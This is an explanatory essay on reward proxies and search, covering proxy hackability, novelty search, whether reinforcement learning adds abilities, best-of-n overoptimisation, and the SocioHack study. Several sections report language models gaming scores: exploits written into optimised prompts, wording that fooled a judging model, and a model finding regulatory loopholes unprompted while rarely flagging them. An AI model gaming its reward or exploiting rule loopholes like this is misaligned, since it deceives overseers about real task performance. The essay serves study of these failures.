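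### Proxies that start out well

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), ask for less. They begin with a *base policy*, such as the way people already drive. A proxy is *correlated* if it tends to be high when the true reward is high in the situations that the base policy encounters. It counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as

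$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Under ordinary human driving, average speed correlates with short commutes, so it can serve as a proxy for them. But in one traffic example, a policy optimised for average speed served commuters worse than human drivers did.

The school example shows how a high correlation can mislead. Suppose that past timetables gave the tested subject one, two, three or four hours equally often. The correlation between *x* and true utility is then 0.95, and average utility is 2.80. If the untested subject is guaranteed one hour, maximising *x* yields a utility of 2.20, which is below the past average, so the proxy is hackable. If it is guaranteed three hours, maximising *x* yields 3.04, which is above the average, so the proxy passes. The proxy would still fail Skalse and colleagues' test, because it ranks (7, 3) above (5,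 5), which has higher true utility. If past timetables had given the tested subject six to nine hours, the correlation would have been −0.95.

This is closer to what a designer needs to know, since a proxy that improves on current practice may be worth using even if it doesn't lead to the best result. But the correlation comes only from familiar behaviour, and a strong search can find behaviour unlike it.

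### When an omission does no harm

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute competes with every other for resources, but real attributes often don't. If volunteers teach the untested subject on Saturdays, filling the school week with the tested one takes no time from it. Pursuing a goal can also harm something that doesn't share its resources. A planner that minimises the van's travel time disturbs residents if the fast routes run past their houses. Sometimes the omitted thing benefits. A shorter route may burn less fuel, so a planner that ignores fuel may still save some. The damage depends on whether higher-scoring options tend to have less of the omitted thing.

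Leaving an attribute out of the goal may do no harm even when attributes share a budget. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes draw on the same five units, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. A unit spent on *y* is worth twice as much as a unit spent on *x*, so people would want *x* pushed to its minimum.

A proxy can also be wrong about every option by the same amount and still be harmless. If the firm's goal omits the seven minutes it takes to unload the van, the planner picks the same route as before. The error matters only if somebody compares the score with an outside standard. If the firm has promised delivery within 40 minutes, route B appears to meet the promise at 34 minutes but actually takes 41.

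Errors that vary between options are also tolerable if they are small everywhere. If the proxy is never more than ε away from true utility, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. In the worst case, the proxy scores the best option ε too low and the chosen one ε too high.

A proxy that is accurate in *most* states can still lead to the worst possible one. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, such a proxy exists however strict the limits on the size and frequency of its errors. They copy the human value function and add a very thin spike at the state people value least, which gives that state the highest score. An accuracy test based on sampled states will almost never detect the spike because it covers so few states.

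A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail, because it may trade them off at the wrong rates. In the school example, the proxy 9 ln *x* + ln *y* counts both subjects and still peaks at (9, 1). Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system running a restaurant with accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both are highest where satisfaction has been sacrificed completely. Even then, the system ends up where no attribute could be increased without reducing another. Their theorems establish only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They consider the spike an unnatural construction and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

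## Which options a search procedure can find

When a proxy greatly overrates a few options, it does harm only if the search finds one of them. Searches miss most of the available options, and can miss even those they are fully able to produce.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a case from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Small neural networks drew the pictures, and visitors chose the parents of each new generation from 15 candidates. After 74 generations, a series of visitors had bred a picture of a skull without a fixed target. Woolley and Stanley then gave the same evolutionary algorithm the skull as its goal and ran it 20 times, for 30,000 generations each. No run reproduced the skull. The algorithm could represent it, since it had already produced it on Picbreeder. But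 the skull's ancestors didn't look like skulls, so a search that rewarded resemblance to the skull discarded them and could not reach it.

### Starting points and candidates

Suppose someone wants to put a wireless router in one of nine spots along a corridor, and the score is the signal strength.

| Spot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

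A *hill climber* compares its current spot with the neighbouring ones, moves to the best of them if that raises the score, and otherwise stops. If it starts anywhere from spot 6 to spot 9, it ends at spot 8, the best in the corridor. If it starts anywhere from spot 1 to spot 5, it ends at spot 2, because both neighbours of that spot are worse. Spot 2 is a *local optimum*, an option that no small change improves.

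More starting points make the search more likely to find spot 8, and three random starts find it at least once 83% of the time. Changing how the search generates candidates also helps. If it can compare spots up to five places away, it can jump from spot 2 to spot 7 and so reach spot 8 from any starting point, but it has to test more spots at each step. The search can also sometimes accept a worse score, as simulated annealing does. This could get the search past the weak signal in the middle of the corridor, though it may also waste tests there.

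### The no-free-lunch theorem

It would be convenient if one search method were best for everything. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, in a precise sense, none is. Take a finite set of options X and a finite set of possible scores Y, and consider every objective *f* that gives each option a score. There are |Y|<sup>|X|</sup> of them. A search tests *m* different options, and may use the scores it has seen to decide what to test next. Let *d* be the list of scores it sees. Then for any two searches *a* and *b*, and any list *d*,

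$$\sum_f \Pr(d \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f \Pr(d \mid f, m, b)$$

Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen, such as the highest one, therefore has the same average for both searches. For example, with three options and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight objectives, and every search that tests two options finds a 1 under six of them. This is because, when every objective counts equally, all possible scores are equally common at each untested option, whatever scores the search has already seen. It therefore makes no difference which option the search tries next.

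The theorem has little bearing on real problems because it weights every possible objective equally, and almost all of them are noise. The nine scores in the corridor can be arranged in 362,880 orders. On average across these orders, a hill climber does no better than testing the same number of spots at random. But in a real corridor the signal mostly changes gradually, so a good spot tends to have good neighbours, and a hill climber can exploit that. Similarly, two van routes that differ by one street usually take about the same time. The theorem does rule out a search that works well without any assumptions, because a method that beats random testing on some objectives must do worse than random testing on others.

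### When progress leads away from the solution

Structure can also mislead a search. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person must first push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call an objective *deceptive* if following it is unlikely to lead a reasonable search to the solution in a reasonable time.

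They tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned the readings into movements. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a good network by starting with simple ones, gradually adding connections, and breeding new networks from those with the best scores. In the goal-directed version, a network scored better the closer its robot finished to the goal. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, and the only route to the goal led away from it at first.

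*Novelty search* kept the same algorithm but replaced the score. A network scored well if its robot finished somewhere that few earlier robots had finished:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the robot's final position, and the μ<sub>i</sub> are the *k* nearest final positions among the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusually novel when they appeared. The first robots to crash into a particular wall score well, but later ones that crash there don't, so the search has to move on to new behaviour. The distance to the goal doesn't affect the score, and the program uses it only to determine when to stop.

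Lehman and Stanley also tried giving each network a random score. Each run could test up to 250,000 networks.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by distance to goal | Solved by novelty | Solved by random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 2 | 5 | – |

In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average, compared with about 56,000 for goal-directed search. In the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than a search guided by random scores.

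Novelty search did almost as badly once the robot could leave the maze, because there were endless new places to finish outside it. Novelty search also depends on someone deciding which differences count. Lehman and Stanley tried describing each robot only by its distance from the goal, so robots in different corners could look identical. With that description, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

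Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, repeated the comparison with a different kind of network and a simpler way of mutating it. The goal-directed search solved the hard maze in none of its 50 runs, while novelty search solved it in 23 of 50. A third method, which scattered rewards around the maze and gave each one only to the first robot that reached it, solved it in 35. Novelty search again outperformed the goal-directed search, but its earlier success rate of nearly 100% depended on the rest of the set-up.

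### Splitting the objective

In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) argue that a search can escape deception without giving up its objective if that objective is split into many smaller ones. In the maze, the robot earns reward for each step towards the goal, and its total reward in each region counts as a separate objective. They choose parents by *lexicase selection*, which puts the objectives in random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then only the best of those on the second, and so on.

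Suppose candidate A scores 9 and 1 on two objectives and candidate B scores 2 and 3. A search that adds up the scores always selects A (10 to 5). Lexicase selection compares candidates on one objective at a time, in random order, so it selects B half the time, when the second objective comes first. A candidate with a low total that does better on one objective can therefore survive long enough to have better descendants.

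One test problem was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. A tour that misses one square scores 63, but it may have almost nothing in common with a complete tour. The experiments compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate found so far for each type of behaviour. Over 10 runs of each method, lexicase selection found longer tours when the board was split into 16 or 64 objectives, and it solved a deceptive maze sooner. MAP-Elites and similar methods generally explored better when the task was to reach as many different places as possible.

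The results show that parts of a score can be useful to a search even when the total misleads it. Variety may still be necessary, because lexicase selection preserves it as a by-product, as Boldi and colleagues acknowledge. They compared their method with MAP-Elites, not with novelty search itself. Splitting the maze by region relies on the same hint as novelty search, that the robot's position matters.

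### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The distinction between what a system can represent and what a search can find also applies to training language models with reinforcement learning. The search starts from a *base model*, the model before this training, and the candidates are the answers it samples. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems, usually makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve any problems that the base model couldn't.

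The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. In a training run done for the paper, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

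Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest questions it had solved in a set of school maths problems. For 24 of the questions, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The same pattern appears in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found that training raised pass@1 from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%.

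The training method helps to explain the pattern. Most of these experiments use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares them with one another. Each answer's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> becomes an "advantage",

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ<sub>r</sub> is its standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer fails, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Training can also lose rare successes. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes a task that the base model solved in 4 of 128 attempts. After ordinary training, four of five runs never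 solved it in 128 attempts. With a method that samples more widely on problems the model keeps failing, all five runs solved it.

### An output with a probability of one in a million

Language models normally give every possible output some probability, however small, so strictly speaking, training can't add an output that was impossible before. Yue and colleagues accept that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct answer, given an astronomical number of samples. The practical question is how many samples it takes.

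If each sample succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To make that chance at least *q*, someone needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{p}$$

| Probability per sample | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | about 30,000 |
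| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it falls from about three million to 299. For most purposes that is a new ability, even though the model could already produce the answer. Unlikely outputs also matter more when a model has many users. A tester who draws 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output, while a service that gives a billion such answers will produce it about a thousand times.

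Experiments can't prove that a model will never find a solution. If a base model fails 1,024 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 340 (at 95% confidence). *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore uses the term "effective support" for the solutions that a model produces often enough to find within a feasible budget.

### Evidence that training can go further

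In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training, in a method called ProRL, let a model solve puzzles on which its base model did poorly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested the idea with programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so the base model couldn't have seen solutions. The base model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions slightly, though it stayed below 1%. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the rate remained below 1% for about 450 more training steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

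In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify strings of symbols by fixed rules, which let them see what it had learned. They then set it problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but the trained model solved many problems within 16 attempts. It had first improved at single steps, then learned to merge several steps into one valid shortcut. These shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 training iterations.

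In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so the models must also have stopped solving 38 that they could solve before. Because a teacher supplied some of the solutions, the gain isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can find such solutions on its own.

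In the same experiments, the effect of ordinary training depended heavily on the starting model. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a US maths competition, it raised one model's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered another's from 20% to 10%. The average change was −0.5 points. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can raise both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model.

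*KARL* (2026) reports that training expanded the range of problems that information-searching agents could solve, with the trained model doing better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a problem is beyond the base model, because a model with a 1-in-100 chance of success on each attempt would fail all sixteen 85% of the time. For example, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In a separate run, though, 2,000 further training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

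The strongest recent evidence for Yue and colleagues' view comes from released models. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models on physics and maths. The trained models improved mostly by finishing within the length limit and by answering correctly more consistently. Problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so this test should have overstated how common new abilities were. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up as new abilities when Yang resampled the models or read their answers.

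### The first success

Qu's experiments reconcile much of this. Three small models learned two operations on strings of digits, until each could do either one almost perfectly. None of them solved any of 150 test problems that required combining the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models, but it raised the third's score from 0% to 48%. The logs showed that the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. After Qu showed one of the two failing models 100 worked examples of combining the operations, its single-attempt success rate rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

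*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found the same dependence on early successes. All four training methods it tested failed on a path-finding task that the base model never solved, but succeeded on an easier version that the base model solved about 20% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore mostly makes existing successes more frequent and can sometimes build new abilities from them, but it is much less likely to produce the first success.

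Partial credit, easier problems and worked examples help because they break a rare success into more common ones. Suppose a solution requires two unusual steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It takes both with a probability of 1 in a million, so a search that rewards only the complete solution needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of finding it. If training also rewards the first step until the model takes it every time, the search needs only about 3,000 samples to find each step. But someone has to know that the first step deserves a reward, and in the hard maze the first step led away from the goal.

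## How different search methods exploit the same flawed score

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights (its numerical parameters), while best-of-n only selects among the model's outputs. Prompt optimisation also leaves the weights alone, but rewrites the model's instructions. If the score rewards length, any of these methods can exploit it: reinforcement learning by making the model wordier, best-of-n by selecting the wordiest outputs, and prompt optimisation by adding instructions to give more detail. The methods can still differ greatly in how soon they find a flaw in the score and how much harm results.

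### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the classic comparison. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each smaller model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

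With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve gets there at 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the divergence, so its decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues had fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict results with up to 60,000.

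Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last one produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this movement may not affect the score. A model that switched from British to American spelling, for example, would diverge from its starting behaviour without giving better or worse answers. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

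Ordinary random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the proxy is real on average, so the true score keeps rising as the proxy does, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They also warn that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

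Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score rose roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. That quantity grows by only 41% between a thousand comparisons and a million. (For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost equally well.)

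The pattern was the same for best-of-n and for the best policy under a KL penalty, an idealised version of reinforcement learning. But real training can shift towards answers that the starting model almost never gives, and neither method could do this because both worked from the same 8,192 sampled answers per question.

### Four shapes for the true score

A rise followed by a fall is only one possibility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction. The winning sample is often one that the proxy overrates, just as the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Whether this overrating outweighs the benefit of selection depends on how true quality changes as the proxy score rises.

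Ranking the model's outputs by proxy score gives each one a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, and a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The percentile of the highest-scoring of *n* samples has density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which concentrates near 1 as *n* grows. Choosing the best of a few samples mainly removes outputs from the bottom of the scale, while choosing the best of thousands leaves only those at the very top. Khalaf and colleagues derive four cases from whether true quality rises or falls with the proxy score at each end of the scale.

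| True quality at the bottom of the proxy scale | True quality at the top | Average true quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Keeps improving |
| Rising | Falling | Improves, then declines |
| Falling | Rising | Declines, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | Declines from the start |

They also claim to prove that the curve can turn at most once. This is true if true quality turns at most once along the proxy scale, but not in general. Suppose a model's outputs, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are 90% worthless, 9% good, 0.9% worthless and 0.1% good, and a good output is worth 1. Average quality is 0.09 with one sample, 0.73 with 25, 0.30 with 250 and 0.95 with 3,000. A developer who saw the first decline and assumed it would continue would miss the higher quality at 3,000 samples.

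In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, the proxy matched the true score except on the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true ones. With about 50 or more samples, a gentler selection rule tuned using the true scores did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n.

### Distance and damage

The density *nu*<sup>n−1</sup> also determines how far best-of-n can move a model. The average of log(*nu*<sup>n−1</sup>) is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log *u*, which is −1/n. This gives

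$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{best-of-}n \,\|\, \text{start}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence equals the limit when scores vary continuously, and is smaller when there are only a few possible outputs, as with the van planner's four routes. The limit is 0.19 for two samples, 1.40 for ten and 5.91 for a thousand.

A limit on movement restricts harm only if the proxy's errors are small near the starting model. Vansh Wahi examines this in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, where the quantity of interest is the overestimate, a policy's average proxy score minus its average true score. Wahi proves two short propositions:

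- If no policy within distance *d* of the start has an overestimate above ε(*d*), then a method that can move at most D can't produce an overestimate above ε(D).
- If one method can produce every policy that another can, its largest possible overestimate is at least as large.

The first proposition gives an upper bound on each method's overestimate, but a method with a higher bound need not have a larger overestimate. The second ranks methods, but only when one method's policies include all of the other's. Whether this is true of training and prompting, for example, depends on the model and the budgets. Even when it is true, the more flexible method may never find its worst policy.

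Wahi's counterexample has three outputs, each with a true value of 0. The proxy wrongly gives the second one a score of 1. Each method can either stay at the starting distribution or move to one other distribution.

| Distribution | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from start | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Method 1 after moving | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
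| Method 2 after moving | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Method 2 ends up with the larger overestimate even though it barely moves, because it moves towards the mistake. Method 1 moves about twenty times as far, but away from the mistake.

If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving a KL distance of *d* changes the overestimate by at most M√(*d*/2). In this example M is 1, so the limit is 0.37 for Method 1 and 0.08 for Method 2. The actual changes, −0.18 and +0.07, are within these limits, but you can't tell from the limits which method made the overestimate worse.

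### Five outputs and two proxies

A slightly larger example shows how the location of a proxy's mistake changes what a search does. In this example, Wahi scores a model's five possible outputs with two proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
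| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without any selection, the average true reward is 0.3085. Proxy A is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly overrates the two rare ones. Proxy B is nearly right about everything except output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the model produces. Best-of-n gives these averages:

| Samples | True reward with A | Proxy score with A | True reward with B | Proxy score with B |
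|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With proxy A, a modest search is very useful. Ten samples usually include output c, the best one, and include output e only 5% of the time. A thousand samples include output e 99% of the time, and the search then selects it because proxy A scores it highest. A developer who tested the system with ten samples and deployed it with a thousand would get higher scores but much worse outputs.

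With proxy B, the same developer would find no safe amount of selection. Even with two samples, at least one is output a 75% of the time, which cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Staying close to the starting model doesn't help either. Output a was already so common that best-of-n with proxy B never exceeds a KL divergence of 0.69, but the true reward still falls to almost nothing. With proxy A, the best result comes at a larger divergence of 1.11.

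Wahi also compares best-of-n with simple stand-ins for training and prompting. The stand-in for training can reweight the outputs freely. It follows the best policy under a KL penalty as the penalty's weight, β, falls to 0.05. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability only along the line from a to e, in either direction and by a limited amount.

| Method | Best true reward with A | True reward with A at the strongest setting | True reward with B at the strongest setting |
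|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, up to 4,096 samples | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Free reweighting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Restricted reweighting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The restricted method looks much safer than the others with proxy A, because it can't put all its probability on output e, but it does worse than free reweighting with proxy B. The table doesn't rank real methods, since the strongest settings are arbitrary and real prompts may not shift probability in this way. It does show that limiting a search to small or simple changes doesn't protect against errors in the score that such changes can exploit.

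### Exploits in prompts and in weights

One clear advantage of prompts is that people can read them. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran an automatic prompt optimiser in environments with exploitable scores. The resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those descriptions made the model behave better and preserved its legitimate improvements.

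Readers can still miss an exploit or fail to foresee what an instruction will do. In a working system that Wahi describes, one prompt revision raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judging model rated more highly. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A reviewer could easily have mistaken the new wording for harmless style advice.

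If training teaches a model a bad habit, the habit is stored in the model's weights, which are much harder to inspect or edit than text. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about charts with a reward that depended only on the format of its output. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Rewards that took the answer into account produced over four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

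Developers often combine these methods, and the combination can be worse than any one of them. Suppose an exploit always gets the top score and appears in 1 of every 10,000 outputs. Best-of-100 returns it about 1% of the time. If a revised prompt makes the exploit appear in 1 of every 100 outputs, best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time. The limit on best-of-n's divergence now applies relative to the model with the revised prompt, not the model with the original prompt. If the developer then trains the model on the selected outputs, the exploit can become part of the weights.

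### Searching for loopholes in 72 rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared search methods on tasks closer to real life. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of these, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed documented loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move these invented systems into fictional worlds.

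A language model reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan in prose. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second language model, the simulator, translates the plan into a list of permitted actions, works out their effects from rules the first model can't see, and calculates a score. After each round, the system adds a rule against every loophole that a plan has exploited.

With each method, the model could write 60 plans per rule system. Reinforcement learning generated six plans in each of ten rounds and updated the model's weights after every round. Iterated prompting showed the model its own growing list of new rules but never changed the weights. Evolutionary prompting combined and altered high-scoring plans. Best-of-n generated all 60 plans at once, without showing the model any new rules. Recall is the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited.

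| Method | Real regulations (32) | Invented (20) | Fictional (20) | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| Best-of-n | 54% | 44% | 61% | 53% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53% | 52% | 59% | 55% |
| Iterated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% | 46% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, where 91% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole, compared with 79% to 84% for the other methods. But its lead over evolutionary prompting was only about one percentage point across all 72 systems, and best-of-n did best in the fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues explain this by the structure of the planted systems. Each system's weaknesses are concentrated around one planted loophole, so a search gains little by adapting after finding that loophole. Real regulations have several weaknesses, so reinforcement learning has more to find as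 the rules tighten.

The model may also have relied on memory, since the real loopholes are public record and it could have read about them before the experiment. Memory alone can't explain why reinforcement learning did better, because all four methods used the same model, but training might be better at drawing out that knowledge. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of search method. With four other models, reinforcement learning found 46% to 52% of the real loopholes, fewer than best-of-n found with the original model.

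When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. They also ran five of the real systems for 100 rounds instead of ten. The scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes, and its later plans often kept an earlier mechanism while following the wording of the rule meant to stop it. In judging its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

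### The 25-fold gap

In the study's rule system about social-media engagement, the best plan from iterated prompting scored 720, and the best from reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as much. This ratio compares only the highest scores in one system, and iterated prompting had the lowest recall on real regulations of any method. It therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is 25 times as good at exploiting rules, or 25 times as dangerous. On real regulations, reinforcement learning found 1.4 times as many of the loopholes as iterated prompting.

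The ratio also depends on an arbitrary scale, because someone had to decide how many points to award for things like views. If the designers had given every plan 10,000 extra points, the plans would rank the same, but the two best scores would be roughly 10,700 and 28,000, and the gap would shrink from 25-fold to 2.6-fold. Still, reinforcement learning in this system found a plan that scored far higher in the simulator than anything iterated prompting found.

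### What the simulator can and can't show

A model trained on a simulator's scores may learn to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. To check for this, Liu and colleagues had people review how the simulator had translated 64 plans into actions. The reviewers accepted 90% of the translations overall, and 86% of those where the simulator had recorded any action. The researchers also used a separate language model to classify whether a plan matched a known loophole, and its labels agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs.

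They also showed the model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. They take this as evidence that the model wasn't simply exploiting quirks in the simulator's scoring, but the evidence is weak because reinforcement learning can repeatedly reward a quirk that the model can't recognise when asked.

The matches with real amendments are better evidence because regulators closed those loopholes long before anyone built the simulator, so the simulator's quirks alone can't explain the matches. SocioHack therefore supports the claim that a model rewarded for its score under a set of rules will often find the kinds of gaps that people have exploited, even if nobody asks it to.

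The benchmark can't show how well such a plan would work outside the simulation. The simulator applies fixed rules for what each action leads to, and the human reviewers checked only whether it had read the plans correctly, not whether a court, a company or a regulator would react the way those rules specify. The benchmark also can't show how often deployed systems behave this way. Plans that match no known amendment are especially hard to interpret. They made up 13% of the distinct strategies that reinforcement learning found in the real regulations, and each could be a loophole that regulators have missed or a plan that would fail in practice.

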